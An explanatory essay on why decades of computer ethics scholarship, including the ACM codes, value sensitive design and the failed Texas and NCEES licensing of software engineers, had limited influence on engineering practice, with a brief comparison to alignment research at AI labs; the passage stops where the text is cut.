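# Why decades of computer ethics scholarship had limited influence on industry engineering practice

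## What computer ethics is and how influence on engineering is judged

Computer ethics is the academic study of the moral questions raised by making and using computers. Its topics include privacy, software ownership, computer crime, job losses from automation, and programmers' duties. Scholars established the field in the 1980s, mostly in philosophy and computer science departments. *The History of Digital Ethics* (Müller, 2022) traces the change in its name from "computer ethics" to "information ethics" to "digital ethics", with offshoots such as data ethics and the ethics of AI.

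Many computer ethics scholars wanted their work to change the software that engineers produced. Four decades later the field has journals, textbooks, conference series and professorships, but the usual complaint is that software engineers work much as they would have without it. How fair that complaint is depends a good deal on what counts as influence, which people who argue about it often define differently.

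### From Wiener to 1985

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, helped design an anti-aircraft gun during the Second World War. The work led him to develop a new science of feedback and control, which he named cybernetics. In two books, *Cybernetics* (1948) and *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he predicted a second industrial revolution and discussed its likely effects on employment, security and the responsibilities of technical people. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Computer and Information Ethics*, the philosopher Terrell Ward Bynum credits Wiener with founding computer ethics, although Wiener never named the field.

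Wiener gave his sharpest warning a decade later, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He began with programs that learned to play checkers and could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He worried that a machine can finish a task long before anyone understands how it did so, and that human criticism may therefore come too late to matter. He imagined that the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may go bankrupt with a mountain of unsalable bottles before learning that the machines should have stopped six months earlier. He warned that people who use such machines had better make sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" matches what they actually want.

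That essay appeared in the journal *Science*, so obscurity does not explain its limited influence. Yet Bynum acknowledges in *Computer Ethics*, an older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that scholars "virtually ignored" Wiener's groundwork for decades. Wiener founded the field, and his work is also its first example of ideas that were published but not taken up.

Donn Parker came to computer ethics from the industry. He worked for Control Data Corporation, a computer maker, until he joined the research institute SRI in 1969, according to the Charles Babbage Institute's *Donn B. Parker (1929-2021)*, and he became the first researcher to study computer crime seriously. In *Rules of Ethics in Information Processing* (1968), which John Weckert later reprinted in the anthology *Computer Ethics*, Parker described a 23-year-old programmer in Minneapolis who ran the program that processed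 a bank's checking accounts and had his own account there. Short of money in June 1966, the programmer added a patch that made the program skip his account when it looked for overdrafts. By September he owed $1,357. Clerks caught him when the computer broke down and they had to do the day's work by hand. His was the first federal prosecution for the criminal use of a computer.

Two months after that discovery, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for the profession, adopted its first ethical guidelines. They would not have applied to the Minneapolis programmer, who belonged to no professional society. The ACM did not intend to enforce them on anyone, and Parker, who chaired the committee responsible, thought "guidelines" was a wise choice of word for that reason.

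Walter Maner named the academic field of computer ethics in 1976. While teaching medical ethics at Old Dominion University in Virginia, he noticed that familiar cases became harder, or changed character, when a computer was involved, and he proposed a separate branch of applied ethics. His colleague Deborah Johnson doubted that computers create wholly new moral problems. She argued that they give old ones a new twist in *Computer Ethics* (1985), the first major textbook, which set the research agenda for more than a decade.

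The other founding text of 1985 was "What Is Computer Ethics?" by James Moor of Dartmouth College, an essay that Bynum, Maner and Fodor reprinted in *Teaching Computer Ethics*. Moor's central idea is the policy vacuum. Computers let people do new things for which nobody has yet made rules. His example was the copying of programs. In 1985, a society that wanted to protect software first had to decide what a program is. If it is the expression of an idea, copyright fits. If it is a process, patents fit. If it is closer to a bare algorithm, perhaps nobody owns it. Moor thought that much of the field's work would be to supply missing concepts like this one so that someone could then write the rules. The theft of an office computer is not a problem in computer ethics, because people already know how to judge burglary.

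Moor also explained why the field would have to reach engineers as well as legislators. Someone who orders a program never specifies everything, and the programmer fills the gaps with judgements that the user cannot see. American Airlines had promoted a reservation service, SABRE, with a built-in bias that sometimes led it to suggest the airline's own flights when better ones were available. Even a programmer who wants a neutral service must decide whether to list airlines alphabetically, how many to show at once, and how far from the requested hour to search, and each of these choices favours somebody.

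### Four routes, and some dates

Scholars have tried to reach the people who make those choices in four main ways. The oldest is the professional code. The second is teaching. From November 1990, the body that accredited American computer science degrees required programmes to cover the social and ethical implications of computing. Design methods came next, above all value sensitive design, which identifies the values of everyone a system affects and turns them into technical requirements. The last began with companies themselves, which hired staff to review products for ethical problems, mostly from the second half of the 2010s.

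| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1980 | Maner's *Starter Kit* for university teachers appears as a monograph |
| 1985 | Johnson's textbook and Moor's essay |
| 1990 | Ethics becomes an accreditation requirement for US computer science degrees |
| 1991 | The National Conference on Computing and Values draws 400 people from 32 US states and seven other countries |
| 1992 | The ACM adopts a new code of ethics |
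| 1995 | ETHICOMP, Europe's first computer ethics conference |
| Late 1990s | Value sensitive design takes shape |
| 1999 | The ACM and the IEEE Computer Society adopt a code for software engineers; the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* begins |
| 2018 | The ACM adopts its current code; the EU's General Data Protection Regulation takes effect; Google publishes principles for its AI work |
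| 2023 | Anthropic and OpenAI publish their first safety frameworks, policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them |
| 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force |
| 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all revised their safety frameworks |

Bynum calls the growth of computer ethics since 1985 exponential, which is roughly accurate by the measures in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (courses, centres, journals and conferences). But these are measures of scholarship, which can grow quickly without programmers hearing of it.

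### Awareness, adoption, decision, outcome

Influence can be judged at four levels. *Awareness* means engineers know of an idea, and *adoption* means they use it in their work. *Decision* means the idea changes what a company builds or releases, and *outcome* means it makes the people affected by the product better off.

The ACM code that preceded the 2018 version asks that a system collect "only the necessary amount of personal information". Suppose a team is building an app for booking clinic appointments, and one engineer is aware of this principle from a university course. She adopts it when she checks the purpose of each field in the sign-up form and finds that booking does not require the patient's location. It affects a decision when the product manager, who had hoped to use location data for marketing, agrees to delay the release for a week while the team removes the field. It affects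 an outcome when thieves copy the database a year later and do not learn where any patient has been.

Influence can fail at any step. The engineer may know the principle but never open the form because nobody gave her the time. She may complete and document the review, only for the manager to ship the app unchanged. Or the team may remove the field while advertising software in the same app keeps sending each phone's location to another company. In that case the team has made a real decision, but the patients are no safer. A survey in which most engineers say they have read a code of ethics is therefore evidence only of awareness, while a count of completed ethics reviews is evidence of adoption.

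An outcome that protects people does not show that ethics influenced the engineering. If a team dropped location tracking because it drained the battery, patients would be protected even though ethics played no part in the decision.

Scholars who study research use in other fields have proposed similar ladders, and one study measured how far researchers' work climbed. Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001), in *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, asked social scientists at 55 Canadian universities what had happened to their research from the previous five years. Of the 1,229 who gave usable answers, 361 (29%) had not passed their results on to practitioners, while 412 (33%) reported reaching the top rung, where practitioners apply the results. The 33% is probably too high, because respondents rated their own work and an answer of "sometimes" counted as reaching a rung. The top rung also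 doesn't measure outcomes, since practitioners can apply a finding without it benefiting anyone.

In the study of Canadian social science, efforts to disseminate research, such as meeting with practitioners to discuss results, made it much more likely that the research left the university at all and somewhat more likely that it was cited. They had no detectable effect on whether practitioners then tried to adopt the work or let it influence their choices. Users' receptiveness mattered at every stage of uptake except the last. These findings may well not apply to computer ethics, but if they do, more articles, talks and courses would be expected to raise awareness, with little reason to expect them to change decisions.

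The early evidence on the lower levels in computing itself consists mostly of personal impressions. Bynum wrote in *Teaching Computer Ethics* that he was always amazed to meet computer professionals who failed to recognise, or perhaps to admit, that their work had ethical consequences. Three decades later, Müller still found practitioners who believed they had no need of ethics because their technology was neutral and their aims were good. Two philosophers' encounters are weaker evidence than a survey, but they suggest that practitioners never reliably reached the first level.

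### How another field measured itself

Software engineering research has faced similar complaints, though it is far closer than ethics to the work of programmers. In the early 2000s, its leaders felt obliged to ask whether it had made any difference. Osterweil, Ghezzi and colleagues reported in *The Impact Project* that the prevailing perception was that it had not. In response, they started with tools that engineers demonstrably used and traced each one back through products, standards and prototypes to the research it came from.

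These studies found that research did influence practice, but slowly. In *Does Software Engineering Research have Impact on Software Engineering Practice?*, Wolf estimated that middleware, the software that connects programs across a network, took 15 to 20 years to go from the first publication of an idea to wide availability in products. Ideas spread most successfully through people who changed jobs and took the ideas with them. At that pace, the computer ethics ideas of 1985 would have reached ordinary practice between 2000 and 2005, and value sensitive design would have done so in the 2010s. It would have been too early in 1995 to conclude that these ideas had failed, but by 2026 the usual delay is no longer much of an explanation for their limited influence.

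Wolf also noticed a dispute over credit. Companies that sold tools for managing versions of code credited researchers for algorithms and reusable code, but tended to regard concepts as "engineering common sense". Because computer ethics supplies almost nothing except concepts, its influence is probably under-recorded. An engineer who shortens a sign-up form, for example, is unlikely to think that a philosopher had any part in it, even where one did.

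The influence of computer ethics also leaves fewer traces than that of software engineering research, because nobody patents a decision such as leaving a field off a form. *Impact of Software Engineering Research in Practice* (2022) analyzed 4,354 patents that cite 1,690 research papers, but still described the practical application of results as an open question, because earlier studies had examined whether research was relevant to industry, not whether anyone adopted it.

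One limit on judging the influence of computer ethics on engineering is that it can pass through law or public opinion. The General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to keep only the personal data they need, so an engineer in 2026 who deletes a location field may simply be following a lawyer's instruction. Privacy scholars contributed to the thinking behind such laws. That influence is real but indirect, and it shows that engineers respond to law, not necessarily that they respond to ethics scholarship.

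The other, more serious limit is that nobody can observe what engineers would have done if the field had never existed. Comparing engineers who took an ethics course with those who did not, or computing with a profession whose norms did change, can reduce this uncertainty but not remove it. "Limited influence" therefore has to mean that people who look for influence on decisions and outcomes have trouble finding it, which does not prove that there was none.

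### Why compare it with alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Much of it happens at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its central problem is recognisably that of the bottle factory. A contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI risk, remarked on the strong overlap with Wiener's 1960 paper.

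What alignment research inherited from computer ethics matters less than the similar position the two fields are in. Both produce findings that are of little use until a company acts on them, and acting may mean delaying a release or shipping a less capable product. The same four levels of influence apply. A lab's engineers can know of a test for deceptive behaviour, run it, hold back a model because of it, and leave the public safer, and any of these can happen without the next. The main difference is that many alignment researchers work on models inside the labs, whereas most computer ethicists wrote from universities about products they had no part in building.

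## Whom the research was written for

Computer ethicists mostly addressed other academics. *From Computer Ethics to Responsible Research and Innovation in ICT* (Stahl, Eden and colleagues, 2014) uses a working definition of the field as the people who attend conferences such as ETHICOMP, belong to the International Society for Ethics and Information Technology, and publish in a few specialist journals. Much of the remaining work appeared in books, and a programmer could spend a whole career without coming across any of this research.

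That alone proves little, because most academic fields look closed when defined by their conferences. Many still reach practitioners through a neighboring applied discipline or a magazine that practitioners read, and computer ethics had a possible route of each kind.

### A neighbouring discipline and a magazine

Information systems, the discipline that studies how organisations build and use computer systems, grew up in the same decades as computer ethics and shared many of its concerns. Yet in *Whatever Happened to Information Systems Ethics?* (2004), Bell and Adam reported that the two had developed almost separately. They checked the research commentaries in *Information Systems Research*, a leading journal. These articles review an area and propose what researchers should study next. None of the nine they listed from January 2000 onwards mentioned ethics, although one from 1996 had.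 Computer ethicists, in turn, rarely cited mainstream information systems research.

Nine commentaries are a small sample, and a later count suggests that there was some coverage, but not much. In *A Review of Ethical Issue Considerations in the Information Systems Research Literature*, Paradice, Freeman and colleagues (2018) found 145 papers on ethical matters in eight leading journals, the oldest journal dating from 1977. That is fewer than four papers a year across all eight. Design seems to have been a minor topic, since the review gives it five pages, compared with nine each for piracy and the obligations of researchers. Some of the piracy papers deal with pricing and copyright enforcement, which are useful topics for a software publisher but offer little that a programmer could implement.

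The magazine *Communications of the ACM*, which both academics and practitioners read and write for, did better. In 1982 it published a self-assessment exercise that used the ACM's code to take readers through ethical scenarios. According to Bell and Adam, this was its only article specifically about ethics in the 1980s, but such articles appeared steadily after a revised version of the exercise came out in 1990. Almost all the later articles referred to ethical theories and offered guidance on applying them.

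Bell and Adam tentatively suggest that the magazine was interested in ethics partly because its readers were practitioners. The ACM was also rewriting its code of ethics in those years, and the magazine was an obvious place to explain it, which may be another reason. Either way, some working engineers could read about ethics there, so a lack of exposure cannot be the whole reason the scholarship had limited influence. Its influence also depended on what it offered those engineers.

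### Why there was so little fieldwork

Stahl and colleagues observed that conceptual and reflective work dominates computer ethics and that empirical research plays a minor part. The usual article takes a concept such as privacy or ownership and uses philosophical ethics to examine the assumptions behind it and make it clearer. This work can be done without visiting a software company, and so can the kind of teaching that *Does computing need to go beyond good and evil impacts?* (2015) criticises, in which courses list the social impacts of a technology and then apply moral theories to them.

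Part of the explanation is Hume's law, the philosophical principle that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". Stahl and colleagues give the example of a study in which the vast majority of respondents think it acceptable to share software. The finding does not make sharing software right, so a philosopher who wants to know whether it is right may see little point in running the study.

Hume's law is a good rule, but it blocks only the inference from facts about behaviour to duties. It gives no reason to avoid factual questions, such as whether programmers can apply a principle or whether a checklist changes anything they build. If anything, it is a reason to investigate them, because even a flawless argument that engineers ought to collect less data does not show whether they will.

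Training is probably the better explanation. Neither philosophers nor computer scientists normally learn how to study people, and Stahl and colleagues noted that computer ethicists rarely discuss questions of method that social scientists treat as central. Information systems researchers had that training and ran many surveys, but Bell and Adam regretted that all the ethics research in *Communications of the ACM* was survey-based. A survey can record how a programmer judges a made-up dilemma, but it is a poor way to find out what happens when somebody in a planning meeting asks whether the product needs a customer's date of birth.

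Stahl and colleagues list the field's "unclear" practical relevance to researchers and practitioners among its limitations. They decline to say whether the complaint is fair, and they point out that information systems scholars argue about their own relevance too. Donald Gotterbarn, who later helped write the 1999 code for software engineers, had made the same complaint about 20 years earlier. According to Gordon, Stavrakakis and colleagues (2021) in *Perspectives on computing ethics*, he was already arguing in 1991 that computer ethics should be about professional conduct and should develop standards of good practice.

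In *The Ethics of Computing*, Stahl, Timmermans and Mittelstadt (2016) produced the first comprehensive survey of the mainstream academic literature, using a detailed qualitative analysis of computing-oriented publications. They examined the ethical issues, the technologies that raised them, the theories and research methods used, and the publications' contributions and recommendations. Stahl (2021) wrote in *From computer ethics and the ethics of AI* that the topics had changed little since the 1980s. Stahl, Timmermans and Mittelstadt concluded that it was time to move to "responsible research and innovation", so that ethical reflection would have "practical and manifest consequences".

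Responsible research and innovation is mainly an approach to governing research. Its supporters want researchers, funders and the public to consider together whether a technology is acceptable and desirable, starting well before any product reaches the market. The European Commission adopted it for all research under Horizon 2020, a funding programme worth more than €70 billion between 2014 and 2020. The part of the budget most directly concerned with it was €462 million, or less than 1%. The advice may well be good, but it is chiefly for people who plan or fund research. An engineer fixing a sign-up form at a company with no public grants has little part in these discussions.

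### From a privacy principle to a requirement

In 1986 Richard Mason, an information systems scholar, set out four moral imperatives for the people who build such systems. As Paradice and colleagues summarize it, the privacy imperative is that systems "should not unduly invade a person's privacy". Few engineers would disagree with this, but it is hard to write code that complies with it.

O'Connell and Herkert's *Engineering Ethics and Computer Ethics* describes the CueCat, a hand-held scanner that makes a good test case. It read bar codes in magazines and similar publications and opened the matching web page, so readers didn't have to type a long address. Each unit also had its own identity code, which made it possible to track what its owner scanned. A team that wants to build a similar scanner and follow Mason has at least seven things to settle, and the answers below are only one possible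 set.

| Step | One answer for the scanner | Help from the computer ethics literature |
|---|---|---|
| Say what privacy means here | Readers control who learns what they read | Plenty |
| Say what makes an invasion "undue" | The company learns more than it needs to open the page | Plenty, but theories conflict |
| Find out what the product does and what people expect | Each scan sends an identity code; readers expect only a web page | Some, mostly surveys of attitudes |
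| Set a rule for this product | The company cannot link two scans to the same scanner | Little |
| Write the requirement | Scanners send nothing that differs between units; the server deletes network addresses within an hour | Little outside research on design |
| Write a test | Two scanners reading one bar code send identical data; day-old server logs contain no network addresses | Little outside research on design |
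| Decide who can grant exceptions | The privacy lead, and not the head of sales | Little |

The requirement mentions network addresses because removing the identity code is not enough. An internet request carries a return address, which can point to the same household for weeks. A team that removed the code but forgot the server logs would have followed the principle in good faith and still kept a record of what people read. Noticing this problem requires knowing how web servers work, which thinking further about the meaning of privacy would not teach.

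The principle also allows more than one design. Another team might keep the identity code, explain it on the box and ask buyers to agree, and could plausibly say that its invasion of privacy was not undue. Computer ethicists had discussed consent at length, but Stahl and colleagues doubted whether the established procedures, which come from medical research, apply to computing at all. Applying them is harder because computing lacks the common aim that unites medicine, a contrast that *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) draws.

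Most computer ethicists stopped around the third row of the table. O'Connell and Herkert complained of texts that discuss policy in general terms and expect readers to fill in the technical details, or even correct them. They blamed computing as well as philosophy, saying that computer scientists prized abstraction, taught "hard" courses that never mentioned ethics, and were tempted to let people outside the profession choose which ethical problems to study and how. They called the result "disciplinary drift". Their own discussion of the CueCat ends with the need to recognise that digital devices can put information to unexpected uses. That is a reasonable place for an article on engineering education to stop, but engineers would still have to fill in most of the table themselves.

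Much of the practical guidance in computer ethics was for an individual facing a dilemma. Mason, for example, recommended "supersession", which means picking the most compelling of several competing ethical principles and defending the choice. Bell and Adam doubted that this resembles real work. People often have to decide quickly, on messy facts that do not fit a ranked list of principles, and their place in the hierarchy may leave them little freedom to choose. Deciding that privacy supersedes marketing does not give a programmer the authority to delete the identity code.

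### Replies to the charge of irrelevance

Defenders of the conceptual work can fairly say that everything else in the table depends on it. Engineers who skip the question of what privacy means are likely to use a technique they already know, such as encrypting the identity code on its way to the company. Encryption would keep eavesdroppers out, but the company would still learn what each person reads. A philosopher who separates secrecy from control over information saves the team from solving the wrong problem. Moor had much this kind of help in mind when he asked what a program is before asking who owns it.

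The research also seems to have addressed subjects that concerned engineers. In November 2019 Gordon and colleagues held focus groups in Dublin and asked 10 people from industry, 23 academics and 22 other citizens what worried them about new technology. All the groups stressed data, including whether it was accurate and representative. The industry group thought that because software teams lacked diversity, nobody asked important questions during design and development. The researchers compared such concerns with literature from the preceding five years and found that it covered them broadly. The 10 industry participants came from a university's list of contacts and cannot represent the whole industry, and the comparison left out older literature. Still, the findings suggest that engineers and ethicists had similar worries, and that the form of the answers was a bigger problem than the choice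 of subjects.

A second defence, which has some merit, is that much of the work was for legislators and the public, so it should not be judged by its effect on programmers. Despite their criticism, O'Connell and Herkert thought that computer ethicists had done much better than engineering ethicists at connecting individual conduct with large social questions. Stahl credits computer ethics with some influence on data protection and intellectual property law, even though its vocabulary never entered public policy debates.

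But this defence seems to conflict with what Stahl and his earlier co-authors wrote in 2014, that mainstream computer ethics had "not spent much effort on practical concerns", among which they counted policy issues. Both can be true if a small part of the field did most of the work that reached legislators. In that case the defence applies to the privacy scholars, but many others had no practical audience of any kind.

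The strongest reply to the charge is that applied work existed all along. Stahl and colleagues acknowledge impact assessments, privacy by design and value sensitive design, as well as a Dutch school of philosophers who linked ethics to the design of technology. It is therefore false that nobody in computer ethics tried to help engineers. The charge still holds in a narrower form, because these researchers were a minority and a programmer who picked up a typical article in the field would probably not have found their work.

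### The field in 2025

The audience has since grown. Bernd Stahl and Susan Winter wrote in *The Future of Professional Ethics in Computing* (Communications of the ACM, 2025) that the discussion of AI ethics reaches far more people than earlier debates did, has more effect on society, and is quickly turning into guidelines, regulation and new structures inside organisations. They see ethical computing as something to be done with people rather than imposed on them, and they asked ACM members to say what worries them and which futures they would like to see.

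Their one reservation was that "ethics" in discussions of AI mostly refers to harm, and a field focused only on preventing harm may shrink into risk management. It would then offer little guidance on dilemmas without a perfect solution, or on how to reconcile people whose interests conflict. That would be a real loss, but the field might have to accept it to be useful to engineers, who already know how to assign a risk to someone, set a limit and test against it.

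AI ethics has a larger audience than computer ethics had, but its ideas are still hard to turn into engineering practice. According to Stahl, industry, the media and policymakers all contribute much more to AI ethics than they did to computer ethics, but the field relies heavily on lists of principles, as biomedical ethics does. *AI Ethics* (2022) cites an interview study of 21 practitioners which found that the existing principles were broad and gave no tangible guidance for building a system. The team with the scanner would have much the same problem with Mason's imperative.

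## Codes of ethics and the failure to license software engineers

The ACM's code of ethics is the best-known attempt to bring principles like Mason's to the people who build software. The ACM keeps four versions in its archive, from 1966, 1972, 1992 and 2018. In older professions a code usually comes with a licence, and a doctor who breaks the rules badly enough can lose the right to practise, but nobody needs the ACM's permission to write software. Some American engineers tried to create a licence for software work, starting in Texas in 1998, but so few people took the national exam that its organisers stopped offering it after April 2019.

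### From penalties to guidance

The 1966 guidelines, which Parker's committee wrote, were advice. In 1972 the ACM adopted a Code of Professional Conduct that listed possible violations and threatened penalties for them. Anderson, Johnson and colleagues, who wrote the 1992 version, explained in *Using the New ACM Code of Ethics in Decision Making* (1993) that professional associations with codes of this kind wanted to convince the public that they deserved to regulate themselves. They needed a way to deter bad conduct, and a code backed by an ethics review board seemed to be the solution.

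According to Kremer's *Social, Ethical and Professional Issues*, a university course summary of the same article, the ACM and many other societies had difficulty setting up a review system. They came to think that self-regulation depends mostly on members agreeing with the rules and wanting to follow them. The 1992 code therefore consisted of 24 "imperatives", which the ACM called statements of personal responsibility. Its drafters thought the most important function of a code was to help individuals make decisions.

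They tested the code on nine invented cases, some of which have firm answers. In one, a designer is planning software for an employment agency, and the client wants it to list white applicants above non-white applicants and men above women. If the client really means to favour white men, the designer should refuse to build the system. Other cases have no firm answer. Diane, a consultant, is designing a personnel database that will hold medical records and salaries, and her client has chosen weak security to save money. Under the code she should explain the risks, which she has already tried to do. She may then have to choose between her contract and her duty to protect privacy, and the authors leave that choice to her. The code describes a dilemma she can already see, but gives her no way to make the client pay for better security.

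The 2018 version went further in the same direction. It replaced "moral imperatives" with "ethical principles", and the ACM (2018) says it is meant to "inspire and guide" professionals and warns that it is not an algorithm for solving ethical problems. But some of its provisions are specific. Professionals should collect only the minimum personal information, define and enforce periods for deleting it, and report signs of risk that might lead to harm. A team building the bar-code scanner would learn that its server logs need a deletion date, but it would still have to decide whether to keep them for an hour or a year.

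The ACM also kept the option of punishing people. Its 2018 code remains a basis for "remediation when violations occur", so the shift from rules to guidance was mostly a change of emphasis.

In 1999, the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society adopted a more sternly worded code for software engineers. It came out of a joint effort, begun in 1993, to establish software engineering as a profession. Its principles state what software engineers "shall" do. For example, they shall be fair to their colleagues and keep learning throughout their careers, as Saylor Academy's *Ethics and Professional Practices* lists them. Neither society could stop someone who ignored the code from working as a software engineer, even though "shall" sounds like law.

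### How the ACM enforces its code

On paper, the ACM has a fairly elaborate complaints system. Under the procedures in force in 2022, anyone may file a complaint against a member, normally within 180 days of the alleged violation. The chair of the ethics committee decides whether to pursue it. If so, the ACM may offer the member a way to put things right, or it may open an inquiry, which it tries to finish within six months. Penalties range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, with bans from conferences, volunteering and ACM publications in between.

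A member who disputes the finding can get a hearing before the ACM's governing Council, which can impose a penalty only if three-fourths of all its members vote for it. A three-person panel can hear the case instead if the member agrees. In 2022 appeals went to the ACM's president, but the ACM now has a separate appeals committee.

The ACM does sometimes penalize violations. Communications of the ACM published a notice that one person had lost their membership and been banned for repeated ethical violations. But such cases are very rare. In the years after the 2018 revision, the ACM received 5 to 10 complaints a year under the code, of which 2 to 5 fell within its scope and had enough evidence to investigate. Over the same period it received about 100 complaints a year about publications, which mostly concern academic authors, and could act on about 35 of them.

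Complaints are probably few because the penalties matter mainly to people whose careers depend on the ACM, though it is also possible that few members misbehave. SIGCHI, the ACM's group for research on how people interact with computers, warns its members that violations can cost them awards, committee posts and places at events. Those penalties are a serious threat to a professor who needs to publish, but a programmer at a bank, who may never have attended a computing conference, would barely notice them.

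The procedures also let the ACM decline a complaint when another organisation has a more substantial interest in it, or when it is already the subject of legal action. These rules are sensible for a society with limited money and no power to demand documents, but they let it decline many of the complaints the public would care about, since a harmful product normally involves an employer and often a lawsuit.

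### Texas starts licensing

Texas has reserved the professional title "engineer" for people with a state licence since 1937. By the 1990s many programmers called themselves software engineers, and companies had begun to award certificates with titles such as Microsoft Certified System Engineer, which worried the state boards that license engineers. Bagert (1999) reports in *Taking the Lead in Licensing Software Engineers* that the Texas board began seriously considering a licence for software engineers in 1997, and that some of its members expected to treat the subject as a branch of electrical engineering. People from the state's computing community objected, and the board formed an advisory committee that included some of them. In June 1998 the board voted to add software engineering as a separate speciality.

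Bagert, who sat on that committee, predicted that licensing would probably spread to most of the United States. By then the ACM had agreed to help write the first exams.

The ACM soon changed course. It appointed an advisory panel in March 1999, and in May its Council resolved that licensing was "premature" and would not solve the problems of software quality and reliability. In June 2000 the ACM withdrew from the committee it ran with the IEEE Computer Society because the Council thought the committee had become too closely tied to licensing. Within about a year and a half, the two societies had adopted a common code for software engineers and then split over licensing, which might have made the code enforceable.

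Opponents also tried to stop licensing through the Texas legislature. A 1999 bill would have halted the licensing of software engineers, at least temporarily, and legalised company certificates with "engineer" in the title. It died in committee, as Bagert reported in *Texas Licensing of Software Engineers* (2002), and nobody introduced a similar bill in the 2001 session.

### The case against a licence

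The fullest statement of the ACM's position on licensing came from its task force on safety-critical software. *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Knight and Leveson, 2002), written by the task force's chairs, explains why its members unanimously opposed licensing even for people who write software on which lives depend. The members included specialists in aircraft software and medical devices, a lawyer, and the ethicist Helen Nissenbaum, so their view is hard to dismiss as indifference to ethics or safety.

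Some of their objections concerned the existing licence for Professional Engineers, which every state offers. Candidates normally start with an eight-hour exam on engineering fundamentals, half of which covers subjects such as chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. Learning all that would leave a computer science student little time for computer science. The licensing exams are multiple-choice, a poor format for judging whether someone can design safe software, and their usual three-year update cycle is slow for computing.

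A better exam could in theory have fixed most of those problems, but changing who had to take it would have been harder. Nearly all states let engineers who work for a company practise without a licence, and companies write almost all safety-critical software. Under the existing laws, the teams building pacemakers and aircraft controls would therefore not have needed a licence, although independent consultants would have.

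Liability was the other main worry. American courts had refused to hear malpractice suits against software engineers because theirs was not a licensed profession. Knight and Leveson expected licensing to change that. Engineers would then need insurance, which cost as much as $50,000 a year in some professions, and juries and insurers might eventually decide what counted as good engineering.

The fear of lawsuits is somewhat at odds with the exemption argument, because a licence that hardly anyone needs would expose few people to them. Whether liability counted against licensing also depended on whose interests came first. An engineer could reasonably fear being judged by a jury that doesn't understand software, but for someone injured by that software, the lack of a malpractice claim was one of the problems a licence might solve.

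### The case for one

Supporters did not claim a licence would guarantee good software, and Frailey (1999), in *Licensing Software Engineers*, thought the demand for a guarantee was beside the point. A degree guarantees nothing either, and medical licensing makes incompetent operations less likely without preventing all of them. He hoped a licence would keep some unqualified people away from dangerous systems and force the field to write down what a competent engineer should know. Accepted standards would also give customers grounds for a lawsuit and competent engineers a defence.

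Frailey's political argument has held up less well. He warned that society would regulate software engineers regardless, and that if computing people refused to take part, others would write the rules. States did not rush to impose licences. Much of the regulation that affected software engineers in later decades covered products and data, and it bound companies without restricting who could practise.

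Early results in Texas gave both supporters and opponents of licensing some evidence. On 14 May 2002, Bagert found 44 people with current licences in software engineering, at employers including IBM, Motorola and the US Air Force. Applicants with at least 12 or 16 years of experience, depending on their degree, could skip the exams under a waiver, though the board examined their applications more closely. Bagert thought that licensing had gone smoothly and knew of no evidence to support the fear that companies would leave the state.

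Kennedy and Vardi (2002), in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, looked at the same four years and found "practically no effect, either positive or negative". Both were professors at Rice, in Houston, and had opposed licensing because they feared it would freeze the curriculum. None of their students had asked about licensing, and their graduates in Texas software companies reported that it was basically invisible there. The only change they could name at Rice was the renaming of their software engineering course to "software construction". They were not neutral observers, but a total of 44 licences in a state the size of Texas is consistent with their account.

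### The exam that few people took

The waiver could not have produced many young licensed engineers. In 2006 Texas ended the route based on experience alone, and until 2013 applicants had to sit an exam in another branch of engineering. A consortium of the Texas board, two IEEE bodies and the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) began campaigning for a software exam in 2007. It argued that software engineers design systems whose failure can hurt the public. The NSPE's examples were emergency dispatching and electrical power grids.

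The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes the licensing exams, made the decision. It wanted evidence that states would use the exam, and ten state licensing boards sent letters of support, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. The exam was first given in 2013. Bagert had guessed in 2002 that it might take ten years or more.

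NCEES counted 81 candidates in the first five annual sittings, or about 16 a year for the whole country. Its rules call for a review when an exam has fewer than 50 first-time takers in two consecutive sittings. NCEES held the review in January 2018, its board voted in February to drop the exam, and the last sitting was in April 2019. The figure of 81 excludes the 2018 and 2019 sittings, though it is often given as the final total. NCEES had 19 registrations for the 2018 sitting. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports 17 approved candidates.

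In April 2017, 15 people took the software exam for the first time, compared with 55 for naval architecture and marine engineering and 317 for chemical engineering. Tim Miller, who ran exam services at NCEES, said software numbers were low partly because graduates weren't taking the earlier exam on engineering fundamentals, so they were unlikely to reach the later one. He also said state boards were not regulating software work, so there was little reason to take the exam.

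Both explanations fit what Knight and Leveson had predicted, and it is difficult to say which mattered more. Laplante, Kalinowski and Thornton, in *A Principles and Practices Exam Specification to Support Software Engineering Licensure*, confirm that many states still exempted engineers working for a company or the government. But chemical engineers have the same exemption, and far more of them took their licensing exam. Their degrees prepare them for the fundamentals exam, while those of many competent software engineers do not. Collins, of IEEE-USA's licensing committee, also emphasised this obstacle, and recommended the computer engineering exam as the remaining route for people who can pass the fundamentals exam.

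Most programmers would have remained unlicensed even if the exam had succeeded. In 2001 only about 40% of civil engineers, the most heavily licensed branch, were Professional Engineers, compared with 10% of electrical engineers. A licence is also mainly a test of competence. A state board can fine engineers for taking on work beyond their skills, or withdraw their licences, but it would probably have had little basis for disciplining someone over a booking app that collects locations for marketing. The failure deprived computer ethics of a possible means of enforcement, chiefly for software that can injure people. The field's other concerns would have needed a different one.

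### Does reading the code change decisions?

Without licensing, the ACM's code of ethics has to work mostly by persuasion. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it works, and as far as they knew they were the first to do so.

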